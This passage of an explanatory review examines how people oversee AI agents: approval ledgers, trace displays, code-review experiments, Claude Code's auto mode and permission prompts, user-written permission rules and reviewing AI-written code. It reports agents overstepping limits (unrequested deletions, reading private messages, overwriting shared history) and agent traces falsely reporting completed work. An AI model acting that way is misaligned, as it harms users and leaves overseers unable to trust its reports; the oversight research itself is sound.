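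The last step, from the log to the ledger, changed only the arrangement of the facts. Unsafe approvals fell from 39 to 29. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the drop at 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect, or slight harm. Each person saw six unsafe requests, so two people who approved everything would account for 12 unsafe approvals, more than the difference between the two groups.

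The gain in comprehension is uncertain for the same reason, with an interval from 4.1 points lower to 14.8 points higher. The evidence for speed is a little better. Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, and the interval (0.1 to 11.0 seconds) just excludes zero. But they rated both screens as much more work than the plain prompt. The researchers didn't preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

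The ledger is meant to spare reviewers the job of connecting distant events, so it should help most with cumulative violations. These are the unsafe approvals by type of request, with the figures for shorter workflows obtained by subtraction:

| Type of unsafe request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
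| Violation that depends on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Violation in a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violation in a shorter workflow | 19 of 60 | 16 of 60 |

The improvement was about 9 points for cumulative violations and 7.5 points for local ones, so the figures don't clearly support that explanation. There was no improvement for violations that depend on a chain of several steps. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to convey a consequence that passes through several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. People using the log approved 23% of these requests, compared with 36% of the other unsafe requests, so there may also have been less room for improvement, but thirty decisions per screen are too few to tell.

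Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a related difficulty in *Foresee*, a study of people who did tasks themselves. They built guidance that shows what a step makes possible later. In digital painting, for instance, a sun on its own layer can be moved freely, but moving a sun on the background layer means redrawing the picture around it. Among 24 participants, exploratory analyses found benefits in painting but not in a game or in mixing cocktails. Some people could match the picture of the result without understanding what it would let them do later. A reviewer could likewise read that an attachment comes from raw rows and still not see why that matters.

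### Who finds the consequence

Every statement participants saw on the ledger was correct. In real use, the software would have to find the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested it separately. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence in six cases. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions.

When the software blocked actions without asking anyone, one small agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attack runs (5%), compared with 52 (43%) when nothing blocked it. None of the four screens came near 5%. With blocking, the agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks instead of 104. Where a program can recognise a violation, blocking it automatically seems safer than showing it to a person. But the software depends on a complete record, and its detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 64% when some events were missing.

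People may also trust a statement that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and propose a further study in which some statements are deliberately false or incomplete.

### When one request in a hundred is unsafe

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which would be a very bad day at most firms. Suppose instead that an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are unsafe, and that people approve and refuse at the same rates as in the experiment:

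| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.5 | about 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 4.3 | 99 | 6.5 hours |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | about 124 | 10.7 hours |
| Ledger | 2.4 | about 140 | 9.2 hours |

The times are rough because they are the median decision time multiplied by 1,000. Compared with the plain prompt, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions, but people would refuse 58 more harmless requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. With the values used earlier for the bank transfer ($30 an hour for the user's time and $10 for each mistaken refusal), the ledger would be worthwhile if the average unsafe action did more than about $230 of damage. Leaking customers' invoices could easily do that much damage, but deleting a draft that someone can restore would not.

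Reviewers also look more accurate on a test set that is half malicious than they would where unsafe requests are rare. In the experiment, people using the ledger refused 108 requests, and 91 of those (84%) were unsafe. With ten unsafe requests in 1,000, the same people would refuse about 148 requests, of which fewer than eight would be unsafe. About 19 in 20 of their refusals would be mistakes, even though they would be just as good at telling safe and unsafe requests apart.

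As with the bookkeeper's 100 plans, overall accuracy doesn't show this. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99% of the time here. The ledger group would be right about 86% of the time, up from 80.8% in the experiment.

The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, either. A user who keeps finding that she has blocked legitimate work will refuse less often, and people presumably read less closely when they expect trouble in one request in a hundred rather than one in two. Both effects would mean fewer refusals of harmless requests and more approvals of unsafe ones. The 2.4 in the table is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and they recommend that future experiments vary how common violations are.

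### Looking for errors in a finished trace

The ledger shows earlier steps before the agent takes its last action. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what people find in a trace after the agent has finished, when they can no longer prevent an error.

Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The first used the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace of steps, summaries and screenshots. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipes wrong in 5 of 10 and the aquarium prices wrong in 10 of 12.

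One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The trace listed all three items as in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six cases of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it used an estimate, and only three of those six participants noticed. Participants complained that the text was long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing something.

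A shorter trace seemed the obvious remedy, so the second study tried three:

| Display | What it contains | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 7.1 min |
| Citation | A short explanation of the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
| Specification | The requirements the answer must meet and the assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

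The flowchart's time in the table is for wrong answers only. Over all answers it averaged 6.5 minutes, the same as the citation display.

Each display had its own three questions, which may explain some of the differences. The participants' explanations are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. The flowchart is the display most like a plan preview, because it lists sensible steps and leaves out most of what happened in them. For example, "Look up the ticket prices" is a reasonable step even if the agent then uses prices for the wrong day.

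Some participants also found the specification hard to follow without seeing the process, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citation display. On average, people liked the full trace least of the four displays, but those who were asked ranked it best for checking an answer.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a click took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

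| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that people recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. So people caught no more errors with the new display, and when they missed one, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the ordinary trace.

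The study had so few participants that the size of these effects is very uncertain. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for false confidence barely excludes it. Participants could also use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's account, so when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the requirement got a tick. The display could therefore make the agent's mistake more convincing. The ledger avoids this problem by taking its facts from a separate recorder, though the recorder can also miss things.

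### Long diffs and files at the end

Reviewing a coding agent's diff is much like reviewing a colleague's code changes. Researchers ran controlled experiments on code review before coding agents became common, and some of those experiments varied the size or order of the diff.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, had 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, look for defects in three sets of changes to a text editor. The small set had 31 lines in two files, and the larger ones had 233 and 490 lines in seven files each. The developers found a larger share of the defects in the small set. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked separately at one kind of defect that appeared in both the small set and a larger one. But everyone reviewed the small set first, so tiredness may explain part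 of the difference.

Finding the kind of mistake they chose for this comparison takes information from two places. In one example, a function moves a column from one position to another, but the code that calls it supplies the two positions in reverse order. Each piece looks fine on its own, as `report.csv` does without the record of how the agent made it. Baum and colleagues measured people's *working memory capacity*, which is how much they could hold in mind while doing another task. People with a higher capacity tended to find more of these scattered defects, but capacity made almost no difference for defects that were visible in one place.

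If memory limits reviewers, putting related changes next to each other should help. Baum and colleagues compared orders that grouped related parts with orders that scattered them, and couldn't tell whether the order affected how many defects people found per hour. They had fewer participants than their calculations called for. As with the ledger, it's unclear whether arranging the same facts better helps.

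There is clearer evidence that people pay less attention towards the end. In an experiment by Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, 106 participants reviewed five short files of similar length, two of which contained a defect. In the first, members at level 2 were supposed to get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. In the second, a missing command made the program double the shipping cost for the UK. Some people saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the others saw them the other way round:

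| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Wrong shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount is statistically significant, but the difference for the shipping cost could easily be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues describe the discount result as 64% lower odds. Odds compare the number of people who found the defect with the number who missed it (34 to 22, against 18 to 32), so this doesn't mean people were 64% less likely to find it. On average, the first file was on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

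Most participants didn't notice the effect. When asked afterwards, 73% said the position of the discount defect hadn't influenced whether they found it. Developers seem more willing to believe that order matters in general. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey in which 64% of developers worried that the usual alphabetical order could make them miss bugs.

Many reviewers follow the order they are given. According to slides published by Never Work in Theory (2022), reviewers began with the first file in more than half of reviews. In the bookkeeper's diff, an alphabetical list would put the `drafts` folder before `issued`, so the invoice for advice about an overdraft, which the search matched by mistake, would come near the end of 1,230 lines.

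Records from real projects also suggest that reviewers miss more in later files, but these records are harder to interpret. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 *pull requests*, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in bug fixes, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. Because more than half of all files were later involved in a bug fix, the measure may reflect how often people edit a file more than what a reviewer missed.

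Rahman and colleagues also found that each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by 60%. But later bug fixes were least common for pull requests of around ten files, not for the smallest ones. They suggest that very small pull requests may not give reviewers enough context.

Splitting a long diff is another option. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, gave 28 developers and students the same changes to a computer game, about 100 lines with three planted defects. Half of them got everything in one pull request, and the other half got two, each with its own purpose:

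| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of a possible 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Average review time | 14.2 min | 13.4 min |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Splitting the changes didn't help people find defects, and they missed more than half whether or not the changes were split. But fewer false alarms would be valuable to someone who approves an agent's actions, because if unsafe requests were as rare as in the calculation above, most of her refusals would be mistakes.

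### How long a plan should be

None of the experiments described so far varied the length of a plan while keeping everything else the same. The Excel prototype limited every plan to seven steps, so it offers no comparison. In the ledger experiment, people using the log approved 33% of unsafe requests in 12-step workflows and 32% in shorter ones. These similar rates don't show that plan length matters little, because the long and short workflows were different scenarios and varied the history of the agent's actions, not the length of its plan. The code-review experiments are about length, but they used diffs, which, unlike plans, show exact changes.

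A plan may be longer because it covers more work or because it describes the same work in more detail. More work gives the user more to check and creates more places where something could go wrong. More detail can reveal a mistake that wasn't visible in the shorter version. An experiment that doesn't separate these two causes could find that length helps, hurts or has no effect, depending on the tasks.

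The second kind of length matters for the bookkeeper. The chance that she catches the mistake about dates is roughly the chance that the preview reveals it, multiplied by the chance that she notices it there. Take some invented numbers:

| Preview | Chance that it reveals the mistake | Chance that she notices it there | Chance that she catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-step plan | 0% | 90% | 0% |
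| Twelve-step plan that gives the rule for choosing files | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Diff of 1,230 lines | 100% | 10% | 10% |

She reads the five-step plan most carefully, but it can't help her because it doesn't specify the date. The longer plan helps her more, even though she overlooks half of it.

A ledger-style statement could in principle improve on all three with a single line above the button: "This selects files by the date someone last saved them, not by the invoice date." But the software would need a way to identify that fact as important. In the auditor's case, it can compare the command with the restriction the user stated, "summary totals only". The bookkeeper never said which date she meant, so there is no restriction to compare.

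## Repeated approvals in deployed agents

Each participant in the ledger experiment made 12 decisions. Someone who works with a coding agent all day may make dozens or hundreds, and may read each screen much less carefully in the afternoon than in the morning. There is little evidence from agents in daily use, and much of it comes from the companies that sell them.

### Plans and permission prompts in Claude Code

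Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%, compared with 97% now. Neither post explains how the company counted, so the rise may not mean anything.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this. Anthropic also writes in the post that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If no more than 3% of commands deserve refusal, a perfectly attentive user would approve at least 97% of them.

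Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows every command starting with `python` permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data. About 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Commands that run this way never produce a prompt, so they aren't counted in the 97%.

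Users also rely on automatic approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic usage study from February 2026. New users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often (about 9%, up from 5%). Some may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent work, which only helps with mistakes that unfold slowly enough to interrupt.

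### What a rejected plan can mean

A rejection rate of 39% includes very different decisions, so it is limited evidence that people read plans and disagree with them. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, a user sends a plan back by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change. A user might do this because the plan would delete the wrong database, because she likes the plan but wants one more test, or because she has changed her mind about the task.

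Some approvals are just as ambiguous. If a user corrects a serious mistake in the plan herself and then accepts it, that presumably counts as an approval. Shift+Tab, which normally switches between permission modes, also approves the plan if she presses it while the question is on the screen.

In the Excel study, 10 of 24 participants (42%) changed the first version of their plan, which contained no planted errors. A similar rate in Claude Code could therefore largely reflect people saying what they want rather than correcting mistakes. Users are also more likely to do this with plans than with commands, since they can easily think of something to add to a plan but have little to add to a command that lists files.

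The rejection rate may also count one task several times. Suppose users start 100 tasks in plan mode and eventually accept a plan for each. If the rejection rate is 39%, they rejected 64 plans and accepted 100. Those 64 rejections could come from 64 tasks with one rejected plan each, or from 16 tasks with four each.

Anthropic doesn't report how many of the plans had flaws, or how many flawed plans users accepted. Without those numbers, the same 39% fits both a careful reader and a careless one. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed:

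| Invented user | Flawed plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Total rejected | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notices most flaws | 18 of 20 | 21 of 80 | 39 | 10% |
| Notices no flaws, but often asks for changes | 8 of 20 | 31 of 80 | 39 | 60% |

Even so, people probably read plans more closely than permission prompts. A plan comes up only once or a few times per task, and many users who see one chose plan mode because they want to review the approach. They may still miss flaws in the plan. Anthropic could test this by changing one step of a plan and counting how many users notice, much as it did with permission prompts.

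### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

For that test, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the test and approved its requests as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

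Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The second model in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
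| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught few of the commands that the automatic check missed, refusing six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, but people would have had to read every command that auto mode let through to stop those six.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This drop is consistent with habituation. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on, so habituation can explain only a small part of the failure unless it sets in almost at once. The post also doesn't report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't randomized, testers who saw the command late may have differed from the others, for example by clicking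 through prompts faster.

### How the automatic check decides

In an earlier version of auto mode, according to Anthropic, actions that couldn't change anything, such as reading a file, went ahead without a check, as did edits inside the project folder. Most other actions went to the second model. It was given what the user had written and the action the agent was about to take, but not the agent's explanations, so those couldn't influence it to approve the action. It first made a quick yes-or-no judgement. If the result was to block the action, it reasoned at more length before deciding.

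In Anthropic's tests, the longer look cut the share of harmless actions that the check blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of cases the check missed from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Because the bookkeeper asked the agent to delete old drafts, an automatic check might likewise treat the `find` command as authorized even though it picks the wrong files.

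The tester study doesn't report how often people refused harmless commands, so it gives only half the evidence needed to judge whether their trust was calibrated. Auto mode has been tested on both dangerous and harmless actions, though in different tests and on different versions. If 10 of 1,000 actions were dangerous, a check that caught 89% of them and blocked 0.4% of the rest would stop about nine dangerous actions and four harmless ones. With the same mix, people using the ledger would refuse about 140 harmless requests. That is a very large difference in false alarms, though the ledger's cases were probably harder, since many of the requests looked innocent on their own.

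### Why the testers may have approved

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. They may also have wanted to finish the coding task, which a refusal would have delayed. A developer whose own unsaved work is at risk has more reason to check the command, so the rate in real work could well be higher than 13.6%.

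It's also unclear how many testers could have recognised the danger. The post calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them "paid developers". Anthropic hasn't published the commands in the post. The study counts an approval the same way whether the person read the command without understanding it or never read it at all, although the first problem calls for clearer prompts and the second for fewer prompts.

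Anthropic commissioned the study and had an interest in the result. The same post announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans from 14 August, and a low score for human review was the main argument for the change. The post did not include the full data or name the vendor. If Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, it may have chosen kinds that its model already recognised well.

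These are reasons to doubt the exact figures more than the finding that the automatic check catches more dangerous commands than people do. If people at work were three times as likely as the testers to refuse a dangerous command, they would still catch only about 41%. The check would have to do much worse on other commands for people to outperform it, and it caught 83% in the earlier test on 52 real cases. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So people do sometimes stop actions that the check would allow, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often.

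Despite the headline figure, Anthropic's August post still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its earlier post calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. Willison, a software developer, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

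Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and the percentages depend on what the monitoring flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the rate there would look lower even if auto mode were no safer. A broad rule may also have allowed some of the harmful actions in manual sessions without showing the user a prompt they could misread.

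### Rules that people set in advance

A user tired of approval prompts could instead decide once which kinds of action to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands.

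The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, which Yan calls *overreach*. They were phoning the airport, adding travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

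One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had been unsure about, which included all seven overreaching ones. Yan had generated the model's decisions beforehand, so they were the same for everyone. Unlike Claude Code's auto mode, this model couldn't block an action, only allow it or pass it to the user. The third group first set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The rule could let the assistant go ahead, require it to ask first or forbid the action.

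| | Approved every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules were the least protected from overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with model review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from the group that approved every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Required actions mostly went ahead in all three groups. Contrary to Yan's two preregistered predictions, the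 rules didn't reliably save time overall, and their outcomes didn't match people's earlier preferences better than the outcomes of model review did.

The groups were not fully random, because Yan recruited more people for the rules group after the first round left it with only 16 usable participants. But among the 94 people from the first round, the gap between the rules group and those who approved every action was slightly larger, at 25 points.

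The rules protected people poorly because most of them only deferred the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. Of the 245 overreaching actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31, "go ahead" rules let 15 through, and the other 199 led to prompts. People approved 133 of those 199 actions. In the private-information category, every action was an overreach, so "never" wouldn't have blocked anything legitimate. Participants couldn't have known that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask first".

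It isn't clear why this group approved more when prompted, because participants weren't asked for their reasons. People with "never" rules saw fewer prompts, so the remaining prompts went to people more willing to say yes. But that can't explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

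Claude Code users tend to write the opposite kind of rule, one that allows far too much. They write their rules while working, often after the same prompt has interrupted them many times, whereas Yan's participants wrote theirs before seeing any prompts. Neither group's rules did much to separate good actions from bad ones.

### Was every approval a mistake?

Overreach means that an action went beyond the task, and some people may have welcomed it. In each group, between 84% and 100% of the people who saw a prompt for the call to the airport approved it, and many of them would probably let a human assistant make the same call. People may also have wanted the lounge passes and travel insurance they approved.

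The participants' own earlier answers are a better standard. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar situations, including a public post they hadn't requested and an assistant that reads their private messages. In the rules group, prompts later appeared for 56 overreaching actions of a kind that the person being asked had said the assistant should never take. People approved 24 of them. The details of the case may have changed their minds, but 17 of the 35 participants approved at least one such action. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high control, so their feeling of control was a poor guide to how often the assistant overreached.

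The experiment also gives a rough test of asking for approval less often. The model-review group saw eight fewer prompts than the group asked to approve every action, and both groups had to decide on all seven overreaching actions. The model-review group approved slightly more of these seven, so there is no sign that fewer prompts made people more vigilant. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and the model-review group may have relaxed because they knew a model was handling the other actions.

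Yan's participants refused 54% to 60% of the overreaching actions when they had no rules of their own, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous. Yan described each action in plain words and told participants that their job was to decide on it, whereas Anthropic's testers saw a command while they had a coding task to finish. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreaching, so participants soon had reason to expect more of them. People evidently can refuse when a prompt is easy to understand and judging it is their main task, but daily work with an agent is more like the testers' situation.

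### Reviewing AI-written code at one company

People have to approve finished code as well as permission prompts. When a coding agent finishes a change, a colleague usually reviews the diff before it is merged into the shared code. According to Anthropic, Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so removing permission prompts may mean more diffs to review.

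*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Plan-Then-Execute*) tracked such reviews at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

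| | Before the target | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without commenting. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

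A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read every line of the diff and had nothing to add. Reviewers didn't treat AI-written changes more casually than others. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written got about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. The decline came from the volume of changes. To keep up, the company sent more changes past human reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically.

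### What steady revert rates can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier pull request, fell slightly over the period. One would expect it to have risen if weaker review had let many more defects through. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down only from 91% to 85%.

The merge rate is a poor measure of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are, and the reviewing had changed. Reverts are more informative because they come after the merge. He and colleagues take the steady revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair.

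But the number of failures can grow even when the failure rate is steady. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. A developer who used to make 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now make 180, about three of them reverts. The revert rate would fall from 2% to about 1.6%.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. With fewer people reading the code, some faults may take longer to find. Developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes, a faster increase than for pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these repaired old defects or new ones. Authors opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-written change, but also about as many extra new features, which suggests that they were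 busier overall. None of these measures covers service failures or code that becomes hard to maintain, and the results come from one company that was unusually keen on AI.

Reverts may even have stayed steady because the missing reviews had never caught much. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, reviewers missed more than half of the planted defects even when finding them was their only task. The AI reviewers may also have caught the defects that people would have caught. The company's records can't separate these explanations, because the volume of code, the share written by AI and the way of reviewing it all changed together. A better test would be to assign some pull requests at random to a human reviewer and track defects for several months.

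Reading less may also be sensible for most code. If a colleague can undo a faulty change the next day, a review prevents only a small loss, as with the file search in the earlier calculation. But if a reviewer approves a pull request unread and it contains a script that deletes old customer records, reverting it after the script runs will restore the previous code but not the records.

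## What developers say they do with plans

Usage data can't show why Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, or whether those who accept a plan still check the work afterwards. Several research teams have asked developers such questions directly. The answers show how and why developers use plans, but not what share of a plan's flaws they catch, because developers can't report the flaws they miss.

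*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants described planning as a way to avoid repairs later. One had learned this by leaving an agent to work alone. It settled an important technical question one way in one part of the project and a different way in another part hours later, so the parts didn't fit together.

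Developers also split large tasks into small ones, so each change touches few files and they can test it separately. They may have to do this themselves, because none of the four coding agents that Kumar and colleagues compared with their Excel prototype lets users run only part of a plan.

### Who writes the plan

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they supervise an agent. The researchers also analysed 102 Reddit discussions, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026.

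In both sources, developers often wrote the plan with an agent and revised it until they were satisfied. Some drafted it themselves and asked the agent to look for gaps. Others described the task and had the agent ask them questions until nothing was unclear, much as the Excel agent did with its users.

Some developers also have agents work on each other's plans. One Reddit user has two models write separate plans, then add the good ideas from each other's. Another has Claude write the plan and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, criticise it until the two agree. A developer quoted in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) repeatedly passes designs through different agents and models.

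Disagreement between two models can reveal a gap in the plan, but agreement is weaker evidence that there is none, because both may have made the same assumption. For example, both could easily take the bookkeeper's "older than a year" to mean that someone last saved the file over a year ago. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed still felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers to the same prompt.

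Developers say they make the decisions, however much the agent contributes. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, analysed the writing of four prominent early users from 2025 and then surveyed other developers in 2026. The early users let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives, but decided on requirements and architecture themselves. By 2026 agents were doing much more, though people were still responsible for the result. The researchers chose the four early users for their strong engineering records, so these users' habits are probably more careful than most.

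A developer can make every decision about a plan and still not know it well. A participant in a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues said she had only a surface-level understanding of code she hadn't written, and the same may be true of a plan that an agent drafted. But a Reddit user said that working on a plan had given them a very clear understanding of the features and the architecture.

Developers were also unsure whether the agent had understood what they wanted. One gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent may write a program for exactly those three places when the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. He could approve a plan that includes "stop at T", since he asked for that, and still get the wrong program.

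Some developers deal with this by adding something more exact than ordinary prose to the plan. One writes the central piece of code himself when the agent's plan misses the point, and Reddit users supply pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) or an example of the result they want. This remedy isn't available to people who can't write code.

### What saved plans contain

Plans saved with a project's code provide evidence that doesn't depend on developers' memories. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, searched 36,710 GitHub projects on 14 May 2026 for plans in folders named after three coding tools. They found 85 plans in ten projects. One Salesforce project contained 66 of them, and a single developer contributed 67, so the collection mostly reflects one person's habits.

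The plans average 876 words, and the longest has 5,227. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes almost four minutes to read and the longest more than twenty. By comparison, the Excel prototype limited its plans to seven sentences. The researchers classified the sections by content:

| Content | Plans with such a section (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Implementation steps | 54 |
| Files and locations | 46 |
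| Testing and validation | 40 |
| Project context | 29 |
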